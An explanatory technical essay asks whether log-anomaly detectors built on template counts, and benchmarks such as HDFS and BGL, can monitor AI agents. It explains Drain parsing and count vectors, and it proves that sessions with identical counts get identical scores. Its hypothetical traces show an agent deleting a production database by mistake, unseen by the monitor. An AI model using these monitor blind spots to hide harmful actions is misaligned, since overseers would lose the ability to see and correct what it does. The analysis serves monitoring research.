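# Can log-anomaly benchmarks based on template counts test the monitoring of AI agents?

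## Log monitoring and the question it raises for AI agents

Log-anomaly detection is the automatic search for signs of trouble in the records that programs write while they run. Operators of large systems rely on it because there are too many records for them to read. *Loghub* (He, He and Zhu, 2020), the paper behind a widely used public collection of logs, gives 50 gigabytes an hour as an example. People who run AI agents now collect similar records and have a similar problem, so the existing detectors are an obvious thing to try. However, the evidence that those detectors work comes mostly from a handful of public benchmarks. Four that researchers often use contain logs from one file system and three supercomputers, recorded between 2004 and 2008.

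### From a log line to a verdict

A *log message* is one line or record that a program writes while it runs. Programmers put print statements into their code, and each time the program reaches one of them it writes a line. He and colleagues give an example from November 2008, when a machine in a file-storage cluster wrote:

`Received block blk_3587508140051953248 of size 67108864 from /10.251.42.84`

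In the log file, a timestamp and the severity level INFO, which marks routine information, come before this text. The words "Received block", "of size" and "from" stand in the source code and never change. The name of the block, its size in bytes and the sender's address differ from line to line. They are the *parameter values*. A wildcard in place of each gives the *template*, which some papers call an event type or log key:

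`Received block <*> of size <*> from <*>`

A *session* is the group of log messages that a detector classifies as a unit. In this file system, the natural session is all the messages that contain the same block identifier, from the block's creation to its deletion. When messages share no such identifier, researchers split the log into time windows or into runs of, say, 100 lines.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Experience Report*, divide the work of a typical detector into four stages:

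1. Collection takes the lines that many machines write and gathers them into one body of raw text.
2. Parsing takes each raw line and returns its template and its parameter values. The program that does this is a *log parser*.
3. Feature extraction takes the parsed messages, groups them into sessions and returns a set of numbers for each session.
4. Detection takes those numbers and returns a score or a verdict, normal or anomalous.

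The simplest output of the third stage is a *count vector*, a list of how often each template occurs in the session. If a system has 29 templates and a session consists of three "received" messages and one "deleted" message, the vector holds a 3, a 1 and 27 zeros. Some detectors skip the parser and read raw or lightly cleaned text, as Ma, Yang and Chen note in *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of 145 papers on log analysis with language models.

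The last stage can be supervised or unsupervised. A supervised detector might receive 700 sessions, 14 of which people have marked as anomalous, and learn what distinguishes those 14. An unsupervised detector receives the same 700 without the marks, learns what most of them look like and gives high scores to sessions that deviate. Many detectors fall between the two and train on sessions already known to be normal. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Log Data* (Landauer, Onder and colleagues, 2022) calls this semi-supervised, while other papers call it unsupervised. The distinction matters for safety work because a supervised detector needs examples of the anomalies in advance, and an operator may have none.

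### Four benchmarks

| Benchmark | System | Recorded | What counts as an anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | Hadoop Distributed File System on 203 rented Amazon machines | 2008 | A block whose sequence of operations the researchers judged abnormal |
| BGL | Blue Gene/L supercomputer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 2005 | A line that carries an alert tag |
| Thunderbird | Thunderbird supercomputer, Sandia National Laboratories | 244 days within 2004–2006 | A line that carries an alert tag |
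| Spirit | Spirit supercomputer, Sandia National Laboratories | Within 2004–2006 | A line that carries an alert tag |

The HDFS dataset comes from *Detecting Large-Scale System Problems by Mining Console Logs* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2009). The researchers ran sample jobs on the cluster for 48 hours and obtained logs for about 575,000 blocks. There were too many sessions to label one at a time, but most had identical counts, so they labelled the 680 distinct count vectors instead, using the source code and help from local Hadoop experts.

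The three supercomputer logs come from *What Supercomputers Say* (Oliner and Stearley, 2007), and the USENIX page that hosts them, *The LANL data*, gives the period of recording. *SDLog* (2025), a paper on sensitive information in logs, dates BGL to 2005 and calls parts of the Loghub collection considerably outdated. *Alert Detection in System Logs* (Oliner, Aiken and Stearley, 2008) defines an alert as a message that merits a system administrator's attention. The taggers worked line by line, using a mixture of expert rules and manual labels.

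The same benchmark name can cover quite different test sets. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) used an excerpt of Thunderbird in which 0.49% of the lines were anomalous. *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (Wittkopp, Wiesner and colleagues, 2021) used the first five million lines, of which about 4.5% are anomalous. Researchers also use their own rules to convert line labels into session labels. For example, *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) cut BGL into windows of 100 lines and counted a window as anomalous if it held at least one alert.

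### How to read a detector's score

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are anomalous. It flags 40, of which 15 are anomalous, so it raises 25 false alarms and misses 5 anomalies.

- *Precision* is the share of flagged sessions that are anomalous: 15/40, or 0.375.
- *Recall* is the share of anomalous sessions that the detector flagged: 15/20, or 0.75.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of the counts it is twice the hits, divided by twice the hits plus the false alarms plus the misses: 30/(30 + 25 + 5), or 0.5.
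- The *false-positive rate* is the share of normal sessions that the detector flagged: 25/980, or about 2.6%.

Even though the false-positive rate is only 2.6%, most of the alarms in this example are false because normal sessions outnumber anomalous ones by 49 to 1.

All four numbers change when the operator moves the alarm threshold. Two other measures are based on the whole ranking of sessions, from most to least suspicious. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal session. *Average precision* is the mean of the precision values at each place in the ranking where an anomaly appears. If a detector ranks ten sessions and the only two anomalies are in places 1 and 4, it correctly orders 14 of the 16 possible pairs of an anomaly and a normal session, so AUROC is 0.875. Precision is 1/1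 at the first anomaly and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.75.

If there are 80 normal sessions instead of 8, ranked in the same proportions, 20 of them rank above the lower-ranked anomaly. AUROC is still 0.875, but average precision drops to about 0.55 because anomalies are now rarer, even though the detector separates them from normal sessions equally well.

For the same reason, the two measures have different baselines. A random ranking scores about 0.5 on AUROC whatever the data. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, points out that its average precision is roughly the share of anomalies. Anomalies make up 2.93% of HDFS sessions and 10.11% of BGL windows in the versions that Xiao and colleagues used, so an average precision of 0.10 is about chance on BGL and more than three times chance on HDFS. The same classifier can score very differently on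 the two measures, with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32 in a simulation in *Metrics reloaded*.

Statisticians disagree about which measure to prefer. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) warns that readers draw wrong conclusions from ROC plots when positives are few. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the popular rule that the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, is generally better in such cases.

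In practice, operators are usually limited by their *review budget*, the number or share of sessions that people can inspect. If 20 of 1,000 sessions are anomalous and reviewers have time to read ten, they can find only half of the anomalies, even with a perfect ranking.

### Where in a log an anomaly shows

Wittkopp and colleagues sort anomalies by the part of the log that gives them away.

A *template anomaly* can be detected from the template alone, such as "Node failed to initialize" among lines that report a successful start. An *attribute anomaly* has a normal template but an abnormal parameter value. The "Received block" line would be one if the sender's address were outside the cluster. A *contextual anomaly* is abnormal only because of the messages around it, such as "Send mail" appearing before "Start mail service".

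To apply these definitions to labelled data, Wittkopp and colleagues compute a ratio. For a template $t$ it is

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{\text{anomalous messages with template } t}{\text{all messages with template } t}$$

A template that occurs in nine anomalous lines and one normal line scores 0.9, the share of its lines that are anomalous. The same ratio gives each message two more scores, one for its highest-scoring parameter value and one for the set of templates around it. One line can score high on all three, so the anomaly types overlap.

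Landauer and colleagues define contextual anomalies more broadly, counting a daily backup that starts at the wrong hour. Under the narrower definition, that backup would not be a contextual anomaly if the neighbouring messages looked the same as usual.

### What an AI agent adds

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model works through a task by picking an action, reading the result after other software carries it out, and then picking the next. Many actions are *tool calls*, which are requests to run an outside function, each with a tool name and arguments. For example, an agent that answers customer mail might call a tool named `send_email` with a recipient, a subject and a text. An *agent trace* is the record of one run, including the model calls, the tool calls with their arguments, and the results.

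Operators keep agent traces partly to find out why a run failed, what it cost, or what happened before a complaint came in, as they do with any log. But an agent also chooses its own actions, often with access to files, accounts or money, and the trace may be the only detailed record of what it did with that access.

The older methods seem easy to apply to AI agents. A tool name resembles a template, its arguments resemble parameter values, and a run makes a natural session. Agent software also often writes its traces in structured form. Xu and colleagues observed that with other structured logs, a detector can skip parsing and go straight to extracting features.

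### Rare, anomalous and harmful

Landauer and colleagues define anomalies as instances with "rare or otherwise unexpected characteristics", which combines rarity with unexpectedness. Discussions of monitoring for safety tend to add harm, and the three ideas need to be kept separate.

An event is rare if it occurs infrequently, but its frequency depends on how it is described. A "Received block" line with its timestamp and block name may occur only once in the log as raw text, while its template is one of 29 that recur across half a million sessions. An event is anomalous if someone who knows the system judges, directly or through a rule they wrote, that it departs from normal operation. Whether an event is harmful depends on its consequences.

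The HDFS study includes a case of rare but normal behaviour. The detector flagged a few hundred blocks because the system had made ten copies of each instead of the usual three. Hadoop experts explained that the system does this when it distributes job configuration files to all its machines.

In Spirit, by contrast, anomalies are common. In the five million lines that Wittkopp and colleagues examined, two templates about a faulty disk drive each account for 380,271 anomalous messages, together about 15% of the lines. Both are among ten alert categories that administrators had missed through years of close reading, until an algorithm by Oliner and colleagues ranked the hours containing them as suspicious.

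Anomalies need not do much damage either. Xu and colleagues saw no catastrophic failure during their experiment, and most of the problems they labelled affected only performance. Harm can also look routine. For example, an agent whose instructions contain a wrong address might send customer records to a stranger every night. Each run would resemble the one before, and nobody would have labelled any of them as anomalous because nobody would know about the mistake.

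An unsupervised detector measures rarity, and a benchmark compares its output with labels of what was anomalous. Xiao and colleagues state that in their evaluation on HDFS and BGL, those labels represent failures and alerts. The person responsible for an agent wants to know about harm. Even for ordinary log analysis, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) found in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* that the field had adopted its standard data sets without closely examining whether they were appropriate.

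If each tool name counts as a template, an unsafe run in which the mail agent calls a tool that no earlier run has used will change the count vector. Sending one message to the wrong recipient won't change it, provided the agent still makes the usual calls in the usual numbers. A good benchmark score for count features is therefore useful to the agent's operator only if the benchmark contains the kinds of rare event that unsafe agent behaviour produces, and if those events affect the counts similarly in both settings. Finding out whether these conditions hold requires comparing the benchmark logs with traces of deployed agents.

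## How a log parser turns messages into templates

An unusual action by an agent can change a count vector if it changes how often the usual templates occur or if the parser gives it a template of its own. Whether it gets its own template depends on how the parser groups messages.

The most direct way to find a message's template is to read the print statement that wrote it, as Xu and colleagues did for HDFS. Operators often can't do this because they don't have the source code of the software they run. They could instead write a pattern by hand for every template, but *A Directed Acyclic Graph Approach to Online Log Parsing* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reports that BGL alone needs 376 patterns. A large system can also gain hundreds of new print statements a month. Most parsers therefore infer the templates from the text of the log.

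Drain, a parser from 2017, is still a common choice. *MicroRCA-Agent* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to trace failures in networks of small services, and its core parser is Drain.

### The Drain algorithm

He, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Drain*, describe a parser that reads messages one at a time and keeps the templates it has found so far in a tree. Each leaf of the tree holds a list of groups. A group consists of a template and the ID numbers of the messages that belong to it. Drain handles each new message in five steps:

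1. It removes values that are easy to recognise, such as IP addresses or block names. The user describes these with regular expressions, which are patterns such as "`blk_` followed by digits". None of the five logs in the paper needed more than two.
2. It counts the remaining tokens, meaning stretches of text without spaces, and follows the branch of the tree for that number. This assumes that messages from one print statement usually have the same length.
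3. It follows further branches for the first token or the first few tokens, since messages tend to begin with fixed words. In a tree of depth $d$, the first $d-2$ tokens matter. A token that contains a digit goes down a wildcard branch, and so does any new token once a node has 100 branches.
4. At the leaf, it compares the message with each group's template, position by position, and picks the template with the highest score.
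5. If that score reaches a threshold set by the user, the message joins the group, and Drain puts a wildcard in the template wherever the two differ. Otherwise Drain starts a new group, whose template is the message itself, word for word.

The score in step 4 is the share of positions with equal tokens. For a message $m$ and a template $t$, both $n$ tokens long, it is

$$\text{sim}(m,t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[m_i=t_i]$$

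where $\mathbf{1}[m_i=t_i]$ is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 if they are not. A wildcard in the template isn't identical to an ordinary word, so it adds nothing to the score.

None of these steps uses the meaning of words, so the parser treats a one-word difference between commands with opposite effects the same way as a one-word difference between file names.

### Three lines from an agent's log

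Suppose that an agent can run shell commands and that its program writes a line for each one:

`Tool run_shell called with rm -r /tmp/build`

`Tool run_shell called with rm -r /srv/prod-db`

`Tool run_shell called with ls -l /tmp/build`

The first command deletes a temporary folder, which is routine cleanup. The second deletes what appears to be a production database. The `ls` command only lists files.

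Assume that the user has set no masks for step 1. Every line then has seven tokens and begins with "Tool run_shell", so a tree of depth 3 or 4, the settings that He and colleagues used, sends them all to the same leaf. The comparisons go as follows:

| Command in the new line | Template at the leaf | Equal positions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r /tmp/build` | None yet | – | – |
| `rm -r /srv/prod-db` | `Tool run_shell called with rm -r /tmp/build` | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
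| `ls -l /tmp/build` | `Tool run_shell called with rm -r <*>` | 4 of 7 | 0.57 |

The `ls` line gets its own template at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.4, it joins the deletions, and the shared template becomes `Tool run_shell called with <*> <*> <*>`. After that, every three-token shell command scores 4/7 against the template and joins it. He et al. used thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5, which would all merge listing and deleting.

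Merging can even remove the tool's name from the template. Take the line `Tool send_email called with bob@example.com Invoice attached`, which also has seven tokens. In a tree of depth 3, the only token the parser branches on is the first, "Tool", so the line reaches the same leaf. It matches the merged template on "Tool", "called" and "with", which gives a similarity of 3/7, or 0.43. This is above a threshold of 0.4, so the parser gives sending mail and deleting files the same template. A tree of depth 4 would keep them apart because it also branches on the second token.

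The two deletions differ only in their path. Raising the threshold above 0.86 would separate them, but almost every new path would then create a new template.

The order of the lines can also change the grouping, even when the actions and threshold stay the same. If the `ls` line comes second, the template still contains the full path `/tmp/build`, so the line and the template match in five positions and score 0.71. At a threshold of 0.6, Drain therefore assigns listing the build folder and deleting it to the same template. The database deletion comes last and matches that merged template in only four positions, so it gets its own template.

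If the user masks file paths, Drain removes them and each line has six tokens. The two deletions become identical, and the `ls` line matches them in four of six positions. This similarity of 0.67 is enough to merge the lines at a threshold of 0.6 as well. The 2018 version of Drain has a similar effect without a mask, because it divides by the number of non-wildcard tokens in the template. In the original order, the `ls` line again scores 4/6.

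Step 2 produces the opposite error by giving similar messages separate templates. `rm -r -f /srv/prod-db` does much the same as the command without `-f`, but its log line has eight tokens, so step 2 separates it from the seven-token line. If an agent's program logs whole e-mails, a text of 40 words and one of 41 will also get separate templates. The 2018 version has an optional step that merges similar templates of different lengths.

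### The parser doesn't discard the values

After the merge at 0.4, an operator can still find out which command the agent ran, because the parsed message consists of the template `Tool run_shell called with <*> <*> <*>` and the values `rm`, `-r` and `/srv/prod-db`. Beck, Landauer and colleagues (2025), in *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models*, call extracting the values trivial once the templates are correct. Drain removes masked tokens before it compares anything, but each group keeps the IDs of its messages, so a program can recover those tokens from the original lines.

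The next stage, feature extraction, discards the values. When He and colleagues tested Drain in an anomaly detector for HDFS, they used the block name to sort messages into sessions, then counted templates without using the sizes or addresses. *MicroRCA-Agent* discards values as interference and merges all messages with the same template into one entry to reduce the volume of data.

An over-general template therefore does the most harm to a detector that uses only templates, because one that also reads the values still receives the word `rm`.

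### Parsing errors in real logs

A parser *over-merges* when it assigns one template to messages that should have different ones, and *over-splits* when it assigns several templates to messages that should share one. Le and Zhang (2021), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing*, looked for both errors in the output of Drain and three other parsers on BGL and Thunderbird.

On BGL, Drain gave the template `machine check <*>` to both `machine check enable`, which is normal, and `machine check interrupt`, which is an anomaly. The two messages have the same word in two of three positions, so any threshold up to 0.67 merges them. This template covers 6,594 messages. Another, `floating point <*> <*>`, covers 6,541, of which only those reading `floating point unavailable interrupt` are labeled as anomalies. In both cases, a wildcard replaces the word that distinguishes an anomaly from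 normal operation, as it does with `rm` and `ls` in the agent's log.

The other parsers made the same kind of error. Le and Zhang count 58,228 misidentified messages on BGL for Spell, 31,298 for IPLoM and 20,154 for AEL. BGL has about 4.7 million messages, so even Spell misidentified only 1.2% of them. A parser can get nearly every message right and still lose the distinction a detector needs to find anomalies.

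Over-splitting inflates the number of templates. For example, Drain split messages about a processor's cache registers into two templates instead of one because it treated words such as "ecc" and "status" as fixed. Le and Zhang report about 80% extra templates on BGL and 72% on Thunderbird. They also found 1,165 templates that occur only once in BGL. A detector that treats rare templates as suspicious will flag some that are rare only because the parser failed to merge them.

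To measure the effect on detection, Le and Zhang gave count vectors to a support vector machine, a standard supervised classifier. Its F1 on BGL was 0.46 with Drain's templates and 0.29 with Spell's, and on Thunderbird it was 0.50 and 0.17. When they corrected the wrong templates for BGL, F1 improved by 29% on average. They proposed a detector that skips parsing.

### Rare templates and templates with many parameters

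For years, researchers tested parsers mainly on samples of 2,000 lines per system. *A Large-Scale Evaluation for Log Parsing Techniques* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced these with Loghub-2.0, a collection of 14 logs with an average of 3.6 million lines. Five annotators independently worked out the correct templates. They agreed fully on about 93% of them and settled the rest by discussion. The average number of templates per log rose from 82 to 249.

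Jiang and colleagues score parsers on two main metrics. *Grouping accuracy* is the share of messages whose group contains exactly the messages it should. *Parsing accuracy* is the share of messages in which the parser correctly labels every token as fixed or variable. A parser that forms the right groups but puts a wildcard in the wrong place scores well on grouping accuracy and badly on parsing accuracy.

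Because both measures count messages, a few very common templates can determine the result. In the log of the data-processing system Spark, a tenth of the templates have more than 10,000 messages each and together make up most of the log. Jiang and colleagues therefore add versions of the measures that count each template once. Suppose a log has 100 true templates and a parser returns 120, of which 66 have exactly the right messages. Precision is 66/120, recall is 66/100, and the F1 score for grouping is 0.60. Drain's average F1 score for grouping fell from 0.75 on the old samples to about 0.55 on Loghub-2.0, although it remained the best of the 15 parsers at grouping.

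Jiang and colleagues then looked separately at the 10% least frequent and the 10% most frequent templates in each log. LogPPT, a parser based on a small language model, scored almost 0.95 on both grouping measures for the infrequent templates and less than 0.5 for the frequent ones. A group of two messages is easier to complete than a group of a million. But all the parsers they present had lower parsing accuracy on infrequent templates than on frequent ones, because a few examples give little evidence of which words vary.

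Drain turns the first message of its kind into a template word for word, treating every parameter value as fixed. If nothing similar follows, the group is correct but the template is wrong. This error is harmless for a detector that only counts groups. Such a detector would give a novel log line its own place in the count vector, unless the line resembled an existing template closely enough to join it. In the example above, `rm -r /srv/prod-db` joins an existing template this way, so it doesn't get its own place.

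The number of parameters mattered more than frequency:

| Templates tested | Parser | Average score on Loghub-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No parameters | Drain | Above 0.95 on all four measures |
| Five or more parameters | LogPPT | 0.16 for grouping, counted by template |
| Five or more parameters | The other parsers presented | At most 0.03 on the same measure |

A score of 0.03 means that the parsers rarely group the right set of messages for such a template. Lines that record tool calls can easily have five or more variable parts, especially if the agent's program prints the arguments as plain text.

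### Does a more accurate parser make a better detector?

A more accurate parser can lead to more false alarms, so the most accurate one may not be the best choice for operators. In their HDFS test, He and colleagues combined several parsers with the unsupervised detector that Xu and colleagues had used. Spell, with a parsing score of 0.87, led to 275 false alarms, while SHISO, with a score of 0.93, led to 1,907. The detector found similar numbers of true anomalies with both parsers, 10,674 with Spell and 11,143 with SHISO.

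Khan, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of log parsing on deep learning-based anomaly detection*, paired 13 parsers with seven detectors, five based on deep learning and two on older methods. They took the correct templates from the source code of the logged systems. For each detector, they computed the rank correlation between parser accuracy and F1. None reached 0.7, their threshold for a strong correlation. On HDFS, one detector had an F1 score of 0.73 when grouping accuracy was 0.37, but only 0.10 when grouping accuracy was 0.40.

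The evidence is limited despite the number of combinations tested. Khan and colleagues had to cut HDFS to about 300,000 messages so that the slowest detector could finish. Their second dataset, Hadoop, had only 11 sessions in the test set, and four detectors labelled all of them anomalous regardless of the parser. In a third dataset, no detector found any of the four anomalies. On HDFS, the support vector machine's results had a correlation of 0.63 with grouping accuracy and 0.65 with template accuracy. Although these correlations fall short of "strong", they suggest that parsing accuracy may matter to a simple classifier.

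Khan and colleagues propose that what matters is *distinguishability*, a concept from earlier theoretical work by Shin and others. Let $\tau^*(s)$ be the sequence of templates that a parser produces from session $s$, and let $L_n$ and $L_a$ be the sets of normal and anomalous sessions. The parser keeps the two sets distinguishable if

$$\{\tau^*(s): s\in L_n\}\cap\{\tau^*(s): s\in L_a\}=\emptyset$$

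Templates fully separate normal sessions from anomalous ones only if no normal session has the same template sequence as an anomalous one. A parser can make many mistakes and still meet this condition, as long as the two kinds of session keep different sequences. Even a perfectly accurate parser can fail to meet it. For example, if one agent run lists a folder and another deletes it, and both commands have the same correct template, the two runs may have identical sequences.

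To test the idea, Khan and colleagues took each parser's output and made a second version that differed in distinguishability, usually by merging the most common templates until at least one normal session and one anomalous session became identical. The detectors never did better on the indistinguishable version. On HDFS, average F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.51 for DeepLog, a detector that predicts the next template in a sequence, and from 0.89 to 0.62 for a random forest. The support vector machine's score fell by only 0.04. Merging also removes information from sessions that don't become identical, which may explain some of the drop.

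Splitting templates as finely as possible doesn't help. The parser LogCluster produced 39,998 templates from the reduced HDFS log, where the correct number is 26. Normal and anomalous sessions then shared almost no templates, but the support vector machine scored an F1 of zero. Khan and colleagues attribute LogCluster's poor results to the excessive number of features.

The parsers rarely failed on HDFS, which may be the most telling result for agent monitoring. Only four of them made any normal and anomalous sessions indistinguishable, and removing at most nine of the 15,026 normal sessions fixed each case. Anomalies in that dataset nearly always change the template sequence, so even a poor parser preserves the difference. An operator can't assume the same of an agent, where normal and anomalous sessions may differ by one argument. The operator can't check either, because that requires sessions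 already labelled as normal or anomalous.

### Parsers that use language models

Since late 2023, researchers have built parsers that use a language model to extract templates from log lines. Calling a model for millions of lines would be slow and expensive, so many of these parsers store each template and reuse it for later lines that match. Loghub-2.0 contains more than 50 million log lines but fewer than 3,500 templates, so a parser that reuses templates needs to call the model for only a small fraction of the lines.

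Beck and colleagues reviewed 29 such parsers and tested seven against five older ones. Only two, LogBatcher and LILAC, clearly beat the older parsers. Using GPT-3.5, LogBatcher averaged 0.83 on parsing accuracy, and LILAC averaged 0.74 when given four labelled examples. Drain, one of the older parsers, averaged 0.41. The gap in grouping accuracy was smaller, with LogBatcher at 0.93, LILAC at 0.86 and Drain at 0.79. All the language models tested are old by late-2026 standards, though the much larger DeepSeek R1 did no better overall than GPT-3.5.

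Beck and colleagues added 2,000 lines from their own audit log, which records user actions and system activity, to the usual benchmarks. It is probably the closest of their datasets to an agent's log. Drain scored 0.21 on grouping and zero on parsing accuracy. LogBatcher, which receives no labelled examples, scored 0.27 and zero. LILAC scored 1.00 and 0.78 with four labelled examples. Those examples covered half of the log's eight templates, but the result still suggests that a few labelled examples can help a lot with unfamiliar logs.

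The newer *DeepParse* (Shetaia and Kauffman, 2026) uses the language model only once, to write the regular expressions for Drain's first step from a sample of 50 lines. Drain then does all the parsing, so identical lines always get identical templates. On 16 benchmark logs, the combination reached 97.6% parsing accuracy and 94.1% grouping accuracy, and it reduced false alarms in a log-anomaly detector by over 30%.

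These parsers are better at telling fixed text from variable text, but they still return a template and a list of values. For an agent's log, greater accuracy may even make count vectors less informative. If the program writes all its tool calls with one print statement, the tool name and the arguments are both variables, so a perfect parser would give every call the template `Tool <*> called with <*>`. Loghub-2.0 likewise labels words such as "root" and "True" as parameters, although a security team would want to know whether a user was root.

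AdaParser is a partial exception among the parsers reviewed by Beck and colleagues. It revises a template if a wildcard has replaced a word associated with exceptions, failures or interrupts. This should separate `machine check interrupt` from `machine check enable`, but it wouldn't separate `rm` from `ls`, since neither command is a failure word. No list of words can determine whether a path is safe to delete, because that depends on the task.

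## What a count vector cannot tell apart

Feature extraction turns a session's parsed messages into numbers. Three common methods use the templates and ignore the parameter values.

### From templates to numbers

Number the templates from 1 to $K$. Let session $x$ consist of the messages $m_1,\dots,m_n$, and let $\tau(m)$ be the template of message $m$. Coordinate $j$ of the count vector is the number of messages with template $j$:

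$$c_j(x)=|\{i:\tau(m_i)=j\}|$$

Wu, Li and Khomh (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Log Representation for Log-based Anomaly Detection*, point out that the length of a count vector depends on the number of templates in the whole log, not the length of the session. In the version of BGL that Xiao and colleagues used, each vector has 2,746 coordinates, and at least 2,646 of them are zero because a window has only 100 lines.

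*TF-IDF*, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, is a weighting scheme from text search. It multiplies each count by a weight that is larger for templates found in fewer sessions. If there are $N$ training sessions and $n_j$ of them contain template $j$, a common form is

$$v_j(x)=c_j(x)\,\log\frac{N}{n_j}$$

Wu and colleagues also tested a version that weights the words of each template and averages the results over the session.

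A *template embedding* uses the wording of the template as well. A model such as Word2vec first assigns each word $w$ a vector $\phi(w)$, so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Xiao and colleagues then compute the vector of template $t$ as a weighted mean of its word vectors:

$$e_t=\frac{\sum_{w\in t}\text{IDF}(w)\,\phi(w)}{\sum_{w\in t}\text{IDF}(w)}$$

Here $\text{IDF}(w)$ is larger for words that appear in fewer templates. The vector of the session is the mean of its template vectors, in which each template counts as often as it occurs:

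$$z(x)=\frac{\sum_j c_j(x)\,e_j}{\sum_j c_j(x)}$$

In the formulas for $v$ and $z$, only the count vector depends on the session, so two sessions with the same counts have the same TF-IDF vector and the same embedding. An embedding can still help a detector treat "connection refused" and "connection rejected" as similar events.

A newer language model doesn't change this if it reads only templates. *NLLog* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each template as a readable sentence and passes it to MiniLM, a small language model that returns 384 numbers per sentence. One of these sentences is "DataNode received block (BLOCK_ID) from (IP):(PORT) (info)". It includes the severity level and the component that wrote the message, but has placeholders in place of the block name and address.

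### Two sessions with the same vector

Suppose that an agent can list files, run shell commands and query a database. In session A, it clears a scratch folder after building some software. Its log includes these lines:

`Tool list_files called with /tmp/build`

`Tool run_shell called with rm -r /tmp/build`

In session B, the agent mistakes the folder with the production database for scratch space, and the same two lines read:

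`Tool list_files called with /srv/prod-db`

`Tool run_shell called with rm -r /srv/prod-db`

All the calls succeed. If the log has seven templates and the parser makes no mistakes, the counts are as follows:

| Coordinate | Template | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Task started by <*>` | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | `Tool list_files called with <*>` | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | `Tool run_shell called with rm -r <*>` | 1 | 1 |
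| 4 | `Tool call succeeded` | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | `Task finished` | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | `Tool query_db called with <*>` | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | `Tool call failed with <*>` | 0 | 0 |

The two vectors are

$$c(A)=(1,1,1,2,1,0,0)$$

$$c(B)=(1,1,1,2,1,0,0)$$

For TF-IDF, suppose templates 1, 4 and 5 occur in every training session, the file listing (template 2) in half of them and the deletion (template 3) in a tenth. The weights are then $\log 1=0$, $\log 2\approx 0.69$ and $\log 10\approx 2.30$, and both sessions have the vector $(0,\,0.69,\,2.30,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0)$. Both also have the embedding $(e_1+e_2+e_3+2e_4+e_5)/6$. The word `rm` affects $e_3$, so a detector may identify a deletion in both sessions, but the word `prod-db` affects neither the TF-IDF vector nor the embedding.

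A better parser could prevent the mix-ups that Le and Zhang found, but it wouldn't help tell sessions A and B apart. Every template in those sessions is already correct, because the path is a parameter.

### Why a better detector doesn't help

Let $f(x)$ be the vector of session $x$, computed in any of the three ways, and let $g$ be any detector that receives only this vector.

*Claim.* If $f(x)=f(y)$, the detector gives $x$ and $y$ the same score.

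*Proof.* The scores are $g(f(x))$ and $g(f(y))$. Since $f(x)=f(y)$, $g$ receives the same input both times, so it returns the same score.

A detector with a random component may return different numbers for the two sessions, but only by chance. More training data can improve $g$ and change the TF-IDF weights and word vectors inside $f$, but these changes apply equally to A and B because their counts are still the same. A larger model is just another choice of $g$, so it can't separate them either. Labels don't help, because if someone marks B as harmful, a supervised detector can learn at best how often sessions with this vector are harmful.

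Shin, Khan and colleagues, in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding the Relationship between Log Parsing and Anomaly Detection*, made the same point about parsing. If a normal and an anomalous session become identical after parsing, they conclude, detection errors are inevitable. Their condition, which Khan and colleagues later tested, concerns sequences of templates. Count vectors have to meet a stricter one:

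$$\{c(s):s\in L_n\}\cap\{c(s):s\in L_a\}=\emptyset$$

where $L_n$ and $L_a$ are again the sets of normal and anomalous sessions. Two sessions with the template sequences $\langle 1,2\rangle$ and $\langle 2,1\rangle$ are different as sequences but have the same counts.

Still, discarding information can be useful. Shin and colleagues argue that a detector learns more easily from fewer distinct templates, so the ideal parser would merge as many messages as it could while keeping normal and anomalous sessions distinguishable. In one of their examples, three of four messages can share a template because only the fourth distinguishes the anomaly. But an operator without labelled anomalies can't tell which merges would make an anomalous session look normal.

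### The cost in false alarms

Suppose the agent clears its scratch folder every day on many machines, so 10,000 harmless sessions have the same vector as session B. The detector gives all 10,001 sessions the same score, so any alarm threshold low enough to catch B also flags the 10,000 harmless sessions. Precision is then 1/10,001, or about 0.01%.

A review budget doesn't solve the problem either. If reviewers can read 100 of the tied sessions and pick them at random, they have about a 1% chance of finding B. Xiao and colleagues also assume a random choice when they calculate recall for a fixed budget. If the budget runs out partway through a tied group, they use the expected result of choosing at random within it.

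More generally, if $h$ harmful and $n$ harmless sessions have the same vector, flagging that vector adds $h$ hits and $n$ false alarms. The precision within the group is

$$\frac{h}{h+n}$$

If three harmful sessions and one harmless session share a count vector, flagging all four gives a precision of 0.75, which most operators would accept. Shared vectors are therefore a problem only when they mix harmful sessions with many harmless ones. Such sharing is normal in logs from repetitive systems. In HDFS, 99.96% of sessions have the same count vector as at least one other session.

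A small mixed group may barely change a benchmark average. Khan and colleagues found that one support vector machine lost only 0.011 in F1 when they made its input indistinguishable, and they explain that sometimes only a few sessions become identical. A detector still can't separate those few sessions, and one of them could record the deletion of a production database.

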